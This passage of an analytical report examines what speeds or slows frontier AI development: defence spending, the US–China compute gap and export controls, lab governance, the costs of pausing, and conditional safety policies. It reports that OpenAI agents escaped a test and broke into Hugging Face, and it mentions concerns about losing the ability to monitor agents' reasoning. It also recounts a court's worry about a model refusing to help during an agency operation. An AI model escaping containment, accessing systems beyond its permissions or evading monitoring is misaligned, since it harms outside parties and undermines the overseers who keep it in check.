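Strategic Computing cost roughly $300 million a year in today's money. The Pentagon's $2.2 billion request for AI research is about seven times that, but it matters much less because private spending has grown so much more. Bowne, a US military lawyer, argues in a doctoral thesis, *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2023), that national security needs and federal money drove earlier military technologies, while commercial companies fund and develop most AI for civilian uses. If the Pentagon stopped funding AI research, some university groups would suffer, but this alone could no longer cause an AI winter, though a withdrawal by investors could.

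### Does defence research crowd out private research?

Military funding could still have a large effect if it led companies to spend more of their own money. It could also lead them to spend less, if military projects hired away their scientists or paid for work they would have done anyway.

Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen tested this in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, using data on industries in rich countries and on individual French firms. They faced a problem like the one in the drug studies, because governments may choose to support industries that are already growing. They therefore used changes in national defence research budgets, which respond to events such as the attacks of 11 September 2001, and predicted how much of each change would reach an industry from its usual share of defence research. When defence spending raised government-funded research in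 an industry by 10%, privately funded research rose by about 5–6% as a result.

This is good evidence about the direction of the effect in general, but the percentage doesn't apply to frontier AI. Suppose private companies spend $100 billion a year on AI research and the military spends $2 billion. A 10% increase in military spending would add $200 million. If private spending then rose by 5%, companies would add $5 billion, or $25 for every extra military dollar, which is hard to believe. The estimate probably works better in industries where the government pays for more of the research.

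Crowding in also requires that companies can buy more equipment and hire more people. While chips are scarce, a large government order could slow frontier labs slightly at first and help them only once factories expand.

### Feedback from the battlefield

War gives weapon makers quick and reliable feedback. A drone crew knows the same day whether a drone got through enemy jamming, and the manufacturer can change the next batch. Jamming in Ukraine has created strong demand for drones that can steer themselves over the last stretch after losing contact with the pilot. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that such guidance could raise the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20% to 70–80%. A commander will pay for that improvement regardless of how the software scores on benchmarks.

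A Pentagon official explaining the drone request to DefenseScoop cited Ukraine's ability to use drones against other drones cheaply and in large numbers. *The Pentagon’s $54 Billion Bet on Autonomous Warfare*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, argues that unreliable hardware and supply problems in an earlier drone programme convinced Pentagon leaders that software matters more than hardware. The proposed budget doesn't fit this claim very well, because little of it pays for software.

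Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, judge that smaller wars in general are likely to speed up military AI competition, because armies can test systems there and others can copy what works. They state that this judgement covers only the direction of the effect, not its size. In one of their examples of how fast techniques spread, recorded drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 260 in the first half of 2023. That case involved the spread of human skill, however, and they found no sign yet of advanced AI spreading the same way.

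Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, doubts that military spending on AI amounts to an arms race. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in October 2025, Scharre noted that AI made up roughly 1% of the US defence budget and described an "adoption competition" instead. In his view, armies gain more from working out how to use a technology than from having it first or having the best version. Most drones in Ukraine were still remotely controlled and did not meaningfully cooperate with each other.

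The 2027 request would raise AI's share of the budget to 4%. Without the $46 billion for computing, the share would be about 1%, so Scharre's figure may hold for another year. The Pentagon's recent reorganisation also fits the idea that adoption is the hard part. A memo described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) orders a new headquarters to begin operating by 1 October 2027 and bring together the services' scattered drone programmes. Training operators and rewriting procedures take years, and a better language model from a frontier lab wouldn't shorten that by much.

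The military incentive could still grow for two reasons. First, if an enemy's machines react faster than people can, a military may feel forced to automate decisions it would rather leave to officers, though Scharre expects this to take decades on land and at sea. Second, AI could become important in cyberwarfare, where Scharre expects the fastest adoption because AI already works in the same environment as its targets. Frontier models matter directly there because a model that is better at programming is usually also better at finding weaknesses in programs.

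### What is known about China

China's armed forces publish records of some of their purchases, which are the best public evidence of what they want. For *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined about 66,000 purchasing records from April to November 2020. They found 343 AI-related contracts, such as those for autonomous vehicles, intelligence analysis and equipment maintenance, and estimated that the Chinese military was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. The centre's later study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), examined nearly 3,000 AI-related contract notices from 2023 and 2024. Many of the winners were fairly young companies with no reported state ownership, though state-owned firms and research institutes remained important.

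Neither study covers secret purchases, and the spending estimate is six years old. Even so, Chinese military demand looks modest beside commercial spending. In 2025 the technology company Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, or about $18 billion a year. If military AI spending had grown fivefold since 2020, it would still be less than half of Alibaba's planned annual investment.

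China also benefits from wars it isn't fighting. Kempkey and colleagues describe an existing exchange of military knowledge among China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. And the Pentagon cites China when it asks for money, so Chinese demand can raise American spending even if nobody outside China knows how large it is. (The next section takes up what governments do about national competition beyond buying weapons.)

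### Anthropic and the Pentagon

An armed force can influence an AI company without buying much from it. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. That is 0.3% of Anthropic's current annualized revenue. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for every lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

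After talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March 2026 under two laws. Such a designation also restricts companies outside the original contract. Manufacturers that sell to the Pentagon may have to stop using Claude for that work, and some may find it simpler to drop Claude altogether.

Anthropic challenged both designations. In August a federal court in California found one unlawful and described it as retaliation for Anthropic's public statements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority read the law behind that designation as not requiring bad intent. The government had shown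 that Claude refused some researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a possible operation as a breach of its terms. The judges thought it reasonable to worry that the model might refuse to help during a real operation.

The majority also found it significant that Anthropic trains the model and could send updates to it. That is true of any lab that sells AI to the government, so other labs have a reason to avoid a similar dispute. Seventeen former national security officials made this point when they asked the court to reconsider, warning that developers may stop setting limits on how customers use their models if any limit the Pentagon dislikes can lead to exclusion (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that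 the administration urged the full court on 18 November to refuse a rehearing.

The designation hasn't visibly slowed Anthropic. Its revenue kept growing quickly after the Pentagon acted, and it has kept the two limits. The Pentagon is still interested in Anthropic's Claude Mythos model because of its skill at cybersecurity. The dispute is more likely to affect what labs let the military do with their models than how quickly those models improve. A smaller lab that relied on defence contractors for much of its revenue would find it harder to refuse the Pentagon.

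## Judging what governments add through national competition

Besides buying weapons, a government can pay for chips, approve power plants, relax rules at home and stop a rival from buying equipment. American and Chinese officials defend many of these measures as ways to win an AI race. But a country can widen its lead by slowing its rival down, so a wider lead doesn't necessarily mean faster progress.

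### What each tool changes

| Tool | Input it changes | Level shift or growth shift |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidies | Money for chips, factories and research | Level, unless they pay for factories that keep expanding |
| Permits and power | How soon new chips can start running | Growth, if power is the limit year after year |
| Public computing | Chips for companies and researchers who couldn't otherwise get them | Level |
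| Procurement | Sellers' revenue | Level |
| Lighter regulation | Time between finishing a model and selling it | Level |
| Export controls | The rival's chips, or its ability to make them | Level for chips, growth for chipmaking equipment |

The table lists regulation as a level shift because removing a fixed delay gives a one-time gain. Suppose a law requires tests that hold up every release by two months. Repealing it would bring every model to customers two months sooner, but later models wouldn't arrive at a faster rate. The repeal may not speed up research at all, since labs use their new models internally before they sell them.

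For policies that change compute, comparing the United States with China gives a rough estimate of how much time each doubling of compute is worth. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) summarises an analysis by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. According to that analysis, the United States has about 16 times as much training compute as China, which should give American models a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen times is four doublings, so each doubling is worth a little over three months. That is much less than the ten and a half months a doubling saves when only compute counts, because both countries also keep finding better methods.

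At this rate, permits that let American labs run 10% more chips would speed them up by about two weeks. A lasting power shortage would matter more. Heffernan, in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that American data centres will be about 49 gigawatts short of power by 2028. Permits may therefore be Washington's strongest tool for speeding up American labs.

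China relies more on public planning. *Top 5 Data Center Projects in China 2026* (Raymond, 2026) reports that China's planning agency wants about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) invested in a national AI computing network between 2026 and 2030. That averages $59 billion a year, compared with the $102 billion that Goldman Sachs expects Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance to spend in 2026. The two sums may overlap, since companies could provide part of the network. Goldman's figure for five American companies is $764 billion.

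### RAND's model of a growing lead

Whether a few months' lead matters depends on whether it grows. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for the research organisation RAND, models two countries after the arrival of AI that can replace any worker. The model follows three gaps between the leader and the follower:

- Technology (T) is how good each country's AI is.
- Deployment (D) is how widely its economy uses AI.
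- Hardware (H) is how much AI it has the chips and data centres to run.

All the gaps are on a logarithmic scale, so zero means the countries are level. The leader begins with an advantage for 3 to 24 months. After that, with the signs rearranged for easier reading, the gaps change each year by

change in T = −aT + b × (the smaller of D and H)

change in D = −cD + rT − a penalty if D exceeds H

change in H = −dH + mY

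where Y is the gap in income. The terms with a, c and d shrink the gaps as the follower copies the leader and builds its own data centres. The other terms widen them. Using AI teaches a country how to improve it (b), better AI attracts more users (r), and higher income pays for more hardware (m).

If there is enough hardware, the lead grows when b × r is greater than a × c. If the technology and deployment gaps would each close at 15% a year on their own, a and c are both 0.15 and their product is 0.0225. The lead then closes if b and r are both 0.1, since their product is 0.01, but grows if they are both 0.2, since their product is 0.04.

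When hardware is scarce, the lead grows if b × m is greater than a × (d − m). If a and d are both 15% and the learning effect is the strongest Sytsma considers (b = 1), m has to be at least 0.02, which on Sytsma's scale roughly corresponds to spending 2% of GDP a year on AI infrastructure. The five American companies' $764 billion is about 2.5% of US GDP, which is already above that threshold but below the 3.5% needed if the learning effect is half as strong.

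The lead also grows whenever *a* is negative, meaning that better AI speeds up AI research enough for the technology gap to widen on its own. The results depend mainly on this assumption. Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with parameters drawn from wide ranges. The lead closed in 21% of them, and in 51% the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In 96% of those extreme cases, *a* was negative.

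These percentages aren't probabilities. Sytsma drew values of *a* evenly from a range that is five-eighths negative, which alone makes the lead grow in about five-eighths of the runs. The lead can also grow slowly. In the runs where it grew without reaching 100 to 1, the leader was on average only 30% richer after 20 years.

Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. Restricting the leader's technology and hardware at medium strength prevented the hundredfold gap in 68% of cases without self-accelerating AI, but only 6% with it. A government that expects AI to accelerate itself therefore has a reason to act early, before anyone can tell whether that expectation is right.

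### Is a lead worth hurrying for?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects this kind of acceleration. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of the essay series *Situational Awareness*, he argues that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would give its owner a decisive military advantage. He also argues that every month of lead would help with safety, because a country that is well ahead can stop to fix problems, while two countries that are level both feel they have to press on.

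Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes a similar case with two scenarios. In one, the United States tightens its export controls and stops Chinese labs from copying its models, and American AI is 12–24 months ahead of China's by 2028. In the other, it does neither, and China is only a few months behind and uses AI more widely in its economy and armed forces. Most of Anthropic's proposals would slow China rather than speed up American labs. They would also protect Anthropic from cheap competitors, so its argument calls for some caution, though it could still be right.

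*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) accepts national security as a goal but argues that dropping safety rules doesn't serve it. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. If a lead disappears within months, Abiri argues, giving up safety rules to get one is not worthwhile, because both countries end up with dangerous AI and no rules.

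The percentages are a weak part of this argument. They come from Stanford's AI Index, which compares scores from Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. Arena's scale has no natural zero, so a percentage difference between scores means little. In March 2026 the best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese one 1,464. The gap is 2.7%, but by the usual formula for such ratings, voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. Easy questions also hide differences that show up on hard tasks.

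The Institute for Progress puts the American lead over China at about six and a half months. That supports Abiri on one point, since China can match any particular American model fairly soon. But American labs release better models in the meantime, so their lead can last even though no single capability stays exclusive. Zilan Qian, a researcher at GovAI, notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind.

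Abiri also argues that good regulation can speed up innovation by making the rules predictable. Much of the supporting research is on environmental regulation, where companies had years to redesign their products. That research shows that rules don't have to slow an industry down, but it doesn't show how much a testing requirement would burden a lab that releases a model every few months.

The disagreement depends mostly on Sytsma's a. If better AI doesn't accelerate itself, a half-year lead is a modest commercial and military advantage that the leader has to keep working to maintain, and Abiri's objection is strong. If it does, the same lead could become permanent. METR's estimates of faster research at Anthropic make the second case more plausible than it was in 2025, but they don't show that the gap between countries is growing.

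### China's plans and its shortage of chips

China's public plans emphasize using AI more than building the most capable model. Its 2017 AI development plan and the more recent "AI Plus" initiative aim to bring AI into manufacturing, healthcare, education and government services, as Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026. These goals favor cheap, reliable models and robots, because a task like detecting faulty parts in a factory doesn't require a model that can prove theorems.

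This emphasis may be partly a response to scarcity, since Chinese labs can't get enough chips to compete at the frontier on equal terms. For example, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. Epoch used satellite images to measure the cooling equipment and estimate from its size how much power the chips draw.

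According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), Horinger's computing capacity grew from the equivalent of 19,000 Nvidia H100 chips in June 2025 to 81,000 in August 2026, and should reach 141,000 in early 2028. But the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has been doubling every seven months. If that continues, Horinger will fall to about 3% of the largest site's capacity by early 2028.

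Horinger is only one site, and not China's biggest, so it can't represent the whole country. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips* describes a site with about six times Horinger's power, where the AI company Z.ai will train its models. Only part of it is running. If it had as much compute per megawatt as Horinger, the full site would hold about 480,000 H100-equivalents. That is more than half of what Huawei will produce in 2026, so filling the site with chips may be harder than building it.

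National totals are uncertain because much of the supply is secret. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated China's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, both by counting chips and by working backwards from what Chinese models need. The Institute for Progress later estimated 4.6 million, rising to 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews. Chinese companies rent about a million of the 4.6 million abroad.

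China has enough electricity for AI. It generates about twice as much as the United States, though industry uses almost two thirds of it. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* compares chip efficiency and suggests that a Chinese data centre gets about 40% as much compute from the same power as an American one with the newest Nvidia chips. China can use extra power to run less efficient chips, but cheap electricity can't replace chips it doesn't have.

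Qian also doubts that China has an advantage in talent. Of 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Chinese labs pay roughly an eighth as much and have less compute for trying out new ideas.

### How export controls slow China and change its methods

The United States restricts sales to China of AI chips and of the machines and memory China needs to make its own. The restriction on machines and memory probably matters more in the long run because it limits how fast China can increase production.

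Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are much weaker, so they provide 880,000 H100-equivalents of compute, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the chip. Chinese production of this memory is growing, and Nvidia's advantage in supply should fall from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. But by then Nvidia will get about 9 times as much compute as Huawei from each gigabyte. If Huawei used only Chinese memory, it would therefore produce about 1% as much compute as Nvidia in 2028.

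Washington has been much less consistent about finished chips. In January 2026 it began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200, an older but still powerful chip, case by case instead of normally refusing them. One condition limits shipments of a product to China to half of what American customers receive (Federal Register, 2026). The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* reports that between December 2025 and May 2026, officials approved 879,000 of the 3.4 million chips that companies asked to ship. It isn't clear how many arrived, and Nvidia says it has stopped shipping H200s to China.

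An H200 has about the same raw computing power as an H100, so these licences cover roughly as much compute as Huawei will make in all of 2026. If each doubling of compute moves labs forward by three months, adding all the licensed chips to China's 4.6 million would move Chinese labs forward by less than a month. Adding all 3.4 million would move them forward by about two and a half months. These estimates are crude because they assume that labs use the same share of the new chips for training.

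In November the government turned back towards restriction. A rule of 16 November requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre in the world that gives companies from China and certain other countries access to more than the equivalent of about 750 H100s. Data centres already serving such companies have 90 days to get a licence, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Before the rule, the Institute for Progress expected China's rented compute to grow from 1 million to 2.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. If the rule keeps rented compute at 1 million, China's total compute will grow 1.5-fold instead of 1.9-fold. That would set Chinese labs back about a month by the end of 2027, and further each year after that if the slower growth continued.

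Chinese labs have found ways to make up for missing chips. One is distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. It helps China catch up with the leading models much more than it helps anyone build better ones. The Institute for Progress credits it with recovering about half of the 13-month lead that compute alone would give the United States. Distillation also saves chips, because American data centres produce the answers. CNAS (2026) notes that once one Chinese lab has copied a capability, others can copy it from that lab.

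Another response is to use compute more efficiently. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that the controls make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies, so a method that needs fewer chips is worth more to them than to an American rival. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* links the shortage to the spread of efficient models that anyone can download. American labs can read about these methods and apply them with far more chips, so the controls may slightly speed up progress at the frontier while slowing China. Anthropic objects that China's shortage of compute for experiments limits these efficiency gains.

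The controls also create a protected market for Chinese chipmakers. Heffernan cites a Reuters report that Beijing has told new data-centre projects with state funding to use only domestic AI chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, American officials hoped that selling H200s would weaken China's drive for chip independence. But Beijing considered requiring companies to buy Chinese chips as a condition for importing American ones, which would have undone part of that effect. China's main chip programmes also began years before the controls, so selling China more chips probably wouldn't end them.

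For the next few years, the export controls deprive China of more compute than they encourage it to produce. Epoch expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. The longer-term effect is harder to judge, because a domestic industry with guaranteed customers could eventually make the controls useless.

### Does race talk change spending?

Most American AI spending would probably continue if China had no AI industry. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta compete mainly with one another, and customers and investors fund them. Chip sales to Chinese buyers also fit poorly with the idea that Washington's first aim is to win a race against China. Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes a 25% tariff on advanced chips that pass through the United States on their way to foreign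 customers, so Washington earns money from the sales.

Even the November rule may have partly domestic causes. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* reports that Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, attributes it to the controversy around Jensen Huang, who had been the industry's best-known opponent of chip controls and had just resigned from Nvidia. China has threatened countermeasures, so the rule could still make the rivalry worse.

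Talk of an AI race has had a clearer influence on arguments about rules. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation but did not pass it, though supporters warned that America would otherwise lose to China. OpenAI and Google also mentioned foreign competition in their requests for the government's AI plan. Companies generally prefer lighter rules anyway, so in these cases competition with China looks more like a justification for seeking them than the cause.

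The rivalry has changed spending more directly in China. Chip restrictions give Beijing a reason to pay for domestic factories and steer customers towards their chips, even when foreign chips are better. Much of this money goes into replacing equipment that China could otherwise have bought, so it advances frontier AI less than the same amount would in an American lab.

The rivalry may have its largest effect when someone proposes slowing down. Amodei argues that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over China, so a lead of six and a half months would allow a delay of at most that long. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. If no lead is ever considered large enough, export controls that widen it won't make a slowdown more likely.

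## Reading the incentives built into AI companies

In an essay that Moran (2026) quotes in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, Amodei called on the whole AI industry to slow down. Zvi concludes from Anthropic's prospectus that the company won't slow down alone. Whether any lab would do so depends on who can overrule its managers, what it has to pay if it stops, and what its staff stand to lose.

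### Who controls the board

OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, so their directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' profits. Each also has a separate body that chooses directors. Google DeepMind has no such arrangement because it is a division of Alphabet.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation chooses all of them | A trust elects four of seven, and the founders control the other seats | Alphabet's shareholders elect Alphabet's board, and its two founders hold about half of the votes |
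| Whom the directors must consider | Only the mission on safety and security, otherwise shareholders too | Shareholders, people the company affects, and its public purpose | Alphabet and its shareholders |
| What other investors can do | Remove some directors with a two-thirds vote | Vote, but not outvote the founders | Vote, but rarely win against the founders |
| Stock listing | Possibly in 2027 | Since November 2026 | Through Alphabet |

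OpenAI's safety rules come from an agreement it made so that the authorities would allow its 2025 restructuring. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The memorandum doesn't mention halting a training run. If the committee stopped a release but researchers kept using the model internally, OpenAI would lose sales, but its research might hardly slow down.

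Critics doubt that the committee would use this power. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists eight Foundation directors, seven of whom also sit on the company's board. Robert Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control is "illusory" because it has never imposed its values on the company. Christiano has since joined the committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he estimates a 15% risk of catastrophic loss of control over AI within three years and says a company can slow development on its own.

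Investors have some power over OpenAI's board, too. They can remove up to a third of the directors in any year by a two-thirds vote, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). At the time of the restructuring, the Foundation held 26% of the shares, Microsoft about 27%, and staff and other investors 47%, so a removal vote would fail if the Foundation and Microsoft both opposed it.

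The Foundation also has a financial interest, because it will receive extra shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this rewards speed. The effect is probably small, because tenfold growth over 15 years is only about 17% a year, and a few months' delay would matter little unless OpenAI permanently lost customers to a rival.

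Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can replace a majority of the board but can't dismiss the chief executive. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the trust's four current trustees: a health-charity executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Zvi thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety one. The seven co-founders have a single special share with 50.1% of the vote on most other matters. Ordinary shareholders can affect the outcome of those votes only if most of the founders can't agree, because the special share then follows the public's votes.

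### Can a guardian say no?

OpenAI's nonprofit board used its power to fire Sam Altman in November 2023. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board gave in. Many employees were loyal to Altman, but they also had money at stake, since they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion.

The law professor Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, a doctoral student, compare this with a dispute at Ben & Jerry's. Unilever had bought the ice cream company and agreed to let independent directors protect its social mission. In 2021 those directors decided not to renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. Unilever lost more than $20 billion in market value over the following months, and then overrode the directors by giving the partner permanent rights.

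Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, reports that Fried preferred Anthropic's arrangement because a large majority of investors could abolish the trust, which would keep the trustees from going too far. The later prospectus moved some of that power inside the company, where, on Zvi's reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. A trust like this is therefore most likely to prevail when staff are divided. If managers and nearly all employees want to keep going, as at OpenAI in 2023, a legal majority on the board may not stop them.

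Google DeepMind's leaders spent years asking for more legal independence, but Google ended those talks in 2021. DeepMind can rely on Alphabet's advertising profits, so it is less exposed to nervous investors than the other two labs. Alphabet also owns Anthropic shares worth more than $100 billion, so it gains something even when Anthropic takes its customers. This gives Alphabet slightly less reason to race against Anthropic.

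### What a stock listing changes

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It sold most of the 980 million shares on offer at $83 each. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that six companies bought another $26 billion of shares privately. Most of the six, including Nvidia, Broadcom and TSMC, profit when Anthropic needs more chips.

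Public shareholders can't order Anthropic to go faster. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the prospectus warns them the company may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its mission. Shareholders influence the company mostly through its share price. At $83 a share, counting every promised share, Anthropic is worth about $1.5 trillion, so it would have to sell about 7% of the company to raise another $100 billion. If the price halved, it would have to sell about 13%.

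However, the listing makes a short pause easier to afford. Anthropic received about $105 billion before fees, excluding the money that went to shareholders who sold some of their own stock. Together with the cash and short-term investments it held in September, that is about $237 billion, enough to cover more than three years of computing bills at the rate for the next twelve months. Although the bills will grow, a shortage of money wouldn't force Anthropic to abandon a six-month pause, but fear of losing customers might.

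OpenAI is under less pressure from public markets for now. Estrada (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* that Altman told Fortune in September the company wouldn't rush to list. Fried expects that if OpenAI's structure made a listing difficult, the company might ask the attorneys general to loosen their agreement.

### What stopping would cost

Fixed computing contracts make a pause more expensive because the lab doesn't save money by using fewer chips. Suppose a lab spends $10 billion a year on compute and uses half of it for training. Pausing training for six months would save $2.5 billion if the lab could return chips at any time, but almost nothing under a fixed contract.

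The lab could offer the idle chips to customers instead. While customers want more than it can supply, a pause in training might even raise its revenue for a few months. Later, rivals release better models and customers leave, but the lab still has to make its contract payments. Long contracts therefore discourage a long pause much more than a short one.

Owning shares gives staff a similar reason to keep going. Anthropic's employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading, but most existing shareholders must wait up to 180 days, until about mid-May 2027, to sell the rest. The co-founders and other large holders may have to wait a year. If Anthropic announced a pause before then, the share price could fall before they could sell.

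The co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. Each holds about 240 million, worth $20 billion at the offer price, so a 10% fall in the share price would cost a founder about $400 million personally and the causes they support $1.6 billion. The pledge reduces the founders' selfish reason to protect the price, but they may still want more money to give away.

### Does higher pay create more researchers?

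In June 2025 Altman said that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, replied that only a few senior people received anything on that scale. The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, accepted about $250 million over four years. Meta also paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive. Other labs had to respond, and The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025.

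These sums seem less strange when compared with the cost of chips. Anthropic is currently spending almost $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure, so a researcher who costs $62.5 million a year is worth hiring if they make that spending 0.2% more productive.

In the short run, though, the offers mostly move people between companies, because nobody can train an experienced frontier researcher in a few months. Barret Zoph left OpenAI in 2024, co-founded the start-up Thinking Machines Lab and returned to OpenAI in January 2026. Such moves can speed up progress by taking someone to a lab with more chips or by spreading methods between labs, but they can also interrupt work at the lab that loses people.

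Economists have seen the same problem in research generally. *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee, 1998) found that much of an increase in American government research spending went into higher salaries. Estimates that ignore this could overstate the spending's effectiveness by 30–50%. The AI offers are probably even less effective at adding researchers within a year or two, since so few people have the relevant experience. Over five or ten years, high pay should attract students and scientists from other fields, but it may also lead some researchers to retire once they have tens of millions of dollars.

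### Safety policies that depend on rivals

All three labs have published policies that say which safeguards a dangerous model needs. All three have also left themselves room to do less if others don't hold back:

- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.
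- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 makes its adoption of the measures depend partly on whether other developers adopt similar ones. It argues that some safeguards do little for society unless everybody uses them.
- Anthropic once promised to pause training if a model became too dangerous for the safeguards it had. It revised this policy in February 2026. Anthropic Lies' *Longitudinal review*, from an anonymous site hostile to the company, describes the new version as replacing some firm commitments with public goals and making some delays depend on competitors. Time magazine reported that Anthropic would consider a delay if its leaders thought both that it was ahead and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

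The companies have a reasonable argument for these clauses. If one careful lab stops and the others don't, it loses its influence over the technology and the world gains little time, only two months in Gan's model.

Critics reply that a promise which lapses under competitive pressure fails when people need it. The company also decides for itself whether the conditions hold. If two labs are roughly level, each can conclude that it isn't ahead, and neither has to wait. Under OpenAI's clause, a lab may relax its standard because a rival did, which may then give a third lab an excuse to do the same.

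Conditions aren't necessarily bad, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model the threat to speed up keeps both firms slow. For that to work, a company also has to say in its policy that it will slow down when its rivals do. The published clauses cover when a lab may relax in much more detail than when it must join a slowdown. OpenAI's Charter comes closest to such a commitment, with a pledge to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and start helping it if it gets close to human-level AI first. OpenAI had to adopt the Charter as part of its restructuring, but Not For Private Gain points out that the pledge isn't in the company's certificate of incorporation, where it would be legally binding.

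### The dismissals at OpenAI

Even a good safety policy depends on employees who are willing to report problems. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, which investigated how the company's agents escaped from a test in July and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

According to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company denied that it had fired the researchers over safety concerns or for speaking out.

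The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports a very different version from the researchers. Korbak said managers told him in person that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni denied leaking intellectual property and said OpenAI objected to how much he spoke to outside safety organisations. Wang warned that remaining staff would learn to keep quiet.

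OpenAI hasn't said publicly what information the researchers mishandled, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. If OpenAI's account is right, employees who raise concerns internally may have little to fear. But even they might become more careful about talking to outside evaluators, since OpenAI's statement doesn't explain what counted as mishandling. The same caution could keep bad news from the Safety and Security Committee, whose powers are of little use if it doesn't know what is happening.

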